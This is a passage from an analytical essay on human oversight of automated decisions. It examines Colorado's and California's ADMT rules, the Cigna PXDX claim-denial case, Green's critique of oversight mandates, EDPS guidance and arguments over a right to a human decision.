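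The manager's employer can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the review, but an employer whose manager hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else could not. The rules list several kinds of relevant evidence, which an employer could document as follows.

| What the employer can show | Records that could support it |
|---|---|
| "An independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is the automated tool) | Dated interview notes and marked work samples |
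| The manager "had the time reasonably necessary" | The number of candidates she assessed that day |
| She had the authority to conduct her own review | A written policy, and past cases in which she went against the score |
| She knew the subject | Her experience in the job she was hiring for |
| The decision "was not consistent with the ADMT output" | The score next to the decision |

A manager can satisfy the last item without having any grounds for her decision. If she rejects the tool's top recommendation on a whim, she has still made a decision inconsistent with the output, and this counts in the employer's favour. The other items concern how she worked, and none requires her to state the reason for her decision.

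The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of the standard. The first counted a judgment as evidence of independence if it was recorded before the decision-maker could see the output. In the second, the test was whether independent information had played a significantly larger role than the output. The department chose the second, but an employer could presumably still use an earlier judgment as evidence of independent review, such as the one that the first field of the record form for discharge decisions would provide.

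The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to an October draft that applied the presumption when the output was consistent with the decision. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because it covers a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently. Crenshaw also argued that it weakens the incentive to have a person review anything.

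A manager's agreement with a tool is weak evidence that she deferred to it. If the tool recommends rejecting 80% of applicants and a manager who never sees its output also rejects 80%, they would agree on 68% of applicants even if their judgments were unrelated. A manager who always follows the tool would agree on 100%, so a single agreement is only about one and a half times as likely from her as from the manager who never sees the output. Agreement doesn't show that a manager judged independently either. Other evidence is needed, and the employer is the one who can produce it.

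The objection about incentives is less convincing, because an employer who can prove a thorough review has no duties under the law for that decision, and so has a reason to conduct one. Timing is a bigger problem. Employers must tell applicants about a covered tool before using it, but the evidence that would take a decision outside the law exists only after the manager has finished the review. A cautious employer will therefore give the notice anyway.

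If the employer fails to rebut the presumption, the law applies to the tool, but this does not mean that the employer discriminated or broke the law. The employer must then give a rejected candidate a description of the decision and the tool's role in it within 30 days. The candidate can also ask for *meaningful human review*, which the employer must provide where commercially reasonable. The statute requires a trained reviewer who has the power to override, has access to the main factors behind the output, considers the available primary evidence, and "does not default to the system output". Under the adopted rules, AI may not assist in this review, and the employer has 45 days to finish it.

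The August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also required the notice to state the principal reasons for the outcome. These had to be specific, such as the applicant's credit score and length of employment, rather than a reference to "internal standards or policies."

Colorado's system is untested. Staney reported on 3 December that the rules were adopted but not yet final, and that a court order had suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge decides a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and employers have 60 days to correct a violation.

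### What each law would make of the four doctors

California's new rules also start on 1 January 2027, but they apply only to tools that make significant decisions without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*). A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

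| Law | Must a person take part? | Must she be able to override? | Must she have grounds? | Must she record them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, according to the regulators | She should consider all relevant data | No, only the extent of human involvement |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes | She must be able to interpret the output | No, but Article 86 may require an explanation later |
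| UK Act of 2025 | Usually only on request, with stricter limits for sensitive data | Not spelled out | Not spelled out | No |
| California | No, but her involvement takes the tool outside the rules | Yes, for her involvement to count | She must analyse the output and other relevant information | Not expressly |
| Colorado | Only on request | Yes, in that review | She must consider primary evidence | Not expressly, but the employer must keep records that show compliance for three years |

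Dr Abel, who walks the patient down the corridor, would satisfy all of these laws. Dr Bell and Dr Chan would have trouble complying wherever a reviewer must look beyond the system's output. Dr Dunn would also satisfy the laws, because she is trained, has the authority and has read the chart, even though she discharged the patient to free a bed. The laws set requirements for what a reviewer can do and what she looks at, which outsiders can check to some extent, but hardly any for how her reasons relate to her choice. Colorado's August draft forbade false or misleading notices, so a notice that gave a medical reason for Dr Dunn's decision would have breached it, but someone would have had to find out that she wanted to free a bed to detect the breach.

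### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A well-documented case of nominal review comes from American health insurance. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported it for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. At Cigna, a system called PXDX checked whether each test or procedure was on the company's accepted list for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor for a signature.

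According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 7,500 hours at Dr Bell's 90 seconds per case. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters about signing off denials in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and doesn't stop anyone from getting care, since the treatment has already taken place.

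PXDX matched codes against a list and was not an AI system in the current sense, but the doctors' signatures had the same role as Dr Bell's. The doctors were qualified and had formal authority but lacked time and any contact with the evidence. A rule requiring only a competent person with the power to override would therefore not have caught the problem. Colorado's rules explicitly mention the necessary time, and the employer's figures would have shown that nobody had it.

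The Cigna case is easily confused with an unrelated 2023 lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs in that lawsuit allege that nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long patients need care after a hospital stay, has an error rate of 90%. They base the figure on how often denials were reversed on appeal. Patients who appeal are likely to have stronger cases than those who do not, so the figure would not show the error rate for all patients even if it were correct.

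### How a duty of oversight can protect a bad tool

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that oversight duties can do harm even when agencies take them seriously. Green surveyed 41 documents from around the world, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, and reads most of the research as suggesting that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. The policies nevertheless make controversial tools acceptable. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition in certain cases if high-impact decisions are "subject to meaningful human review".

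An agency that promises human review can say that a person will catch the tool's mistakes, instead of having to defend its error rate and its suitability for the decision. If the reviewer misses the mistakes, the agency and the vendor can blame her, which makes her the moral crumple zone. Green concludes that oversight then gives a false sense of security and leaves the tool's faults in place.

Green proposes that agencies justify a tool before they adopt it. First, the agency must explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. If a tool violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, adding a reviewer does not make it acceptable. The agency then publishes this justification, and it may not use the tool until the public review ends in approval.

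The veto condition specifies what the evidence would have to show. If a hospital's discharge system is right 95% of the time and there are only two options, doctors must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one to meet it. If they reject 2% of the right ones, they have to reject more than 38% of the wrong ones. The hospital could measure both rates with invented patients before it buys the system. But a one-morning test would not reveal how attentive the doctors are after six months, so the hospital would have to repeat it.

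Green's summary of the research is too sweeping for some settings. In some of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, the clinicians improved on the AI. This strengthens the case for requiring evidence, because an agency cannot tell from a general rule which kind of setting it has. The public approval stage is harder to defend as a requirement for every tool, because it would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones, and a small agency may lack the staff to run the tests.

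The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, made a related criticism in September 2025. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) identifies assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of a reviewer, including these:

- *The system will stay within the conditions it was built for.* In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky.
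- *It will hand over unusual cases.* A system may have no mechanism for doing so, even when it detects that it is uncertain.
- *It does not influence the reviewer's judgment.* In a study of 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms, accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.
- *A decision is not automated if a person supervises it.* Police officers in Durham, England, had the final say on how to treat suspects but reportedly often followed a risk tool.
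- *The reviewer has the authority to decide.* When an algorithm set British exam grades in 2020, the external advisory group had no power to change how it was used.
- *People and machines together do better.* The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots struggled to override an automated system before two fatal crashes.

The mammogram study is stronger evidence of deference than the Durham example because it compared right and wrong suggestions directly, whereas frequent agreement does not show that the Durham officers deferred to the tool. The EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default" wherever reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, under which the organisation would treat the system as if it operated alone. This advice is not legally binding, unlike Colorado's presumption. A hospital that followed the advice would ask whether it would trust the discharge system without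 Dr Bell, and would not count his signature as a safeguard until it had evidence that he catches errors.

### The case for keeping a human decision-maker

Neither Green nor the EDPS wants to hand decisions over to machines. Green accepts that officials such as judges and social workers need discretion, because public policies have conflicting goals and an algorithm cannot depart from its rules when a case differs from those its designers expected. Reuben Binns likewise argues in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020) that treating someone justly can require attention to their particular circumstances. A system that sorts people by what they have in common with earlier cases may not provide that attention, however accurate it is on average.

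Aziz Huq disagrees that this amounts to a general entitlement. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that human decisions can be as opaque and biased as a machine's, and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would serve people better. This is persuasive for a question such as how likely a patient is to return to hospital. It is much less persuasive for whether she should give up her flat, because no track record can settle that. The argument for a human decision-maker also depends on how much attention that person gives, since a patient gets no individual consideration from a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on her.

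The law can also let human review come after the decision. Under the British and Colorado rules, an organisation may decide automatically and provide a human reviewer when the affected person objects. Suppose the discharge system decides alone and is wrong about 5% of patients. Half of the patients it is wrong about object, as do 5% of the others. About a third of the objections then concern wrong decisions. A doctor who reviews only these patients needs to be about twice as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one to improve the outcome, compared with 19 times as likely if she reviewed every patient. She would also have time to examine each patient properly, and the patient could tell her about the niece.

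But half of the wrong decisions in this example never reach the doctor. The share could be far higher in practice, since people may not know that a system decided about them or may be too ill to object. According to the ProPublica report, Cigna assumed in internal documents that only about 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. Patients would also have to object to a discharge before they went home. A hospital that relied on objections would therefore need to check a random sample of the patients who did not object.
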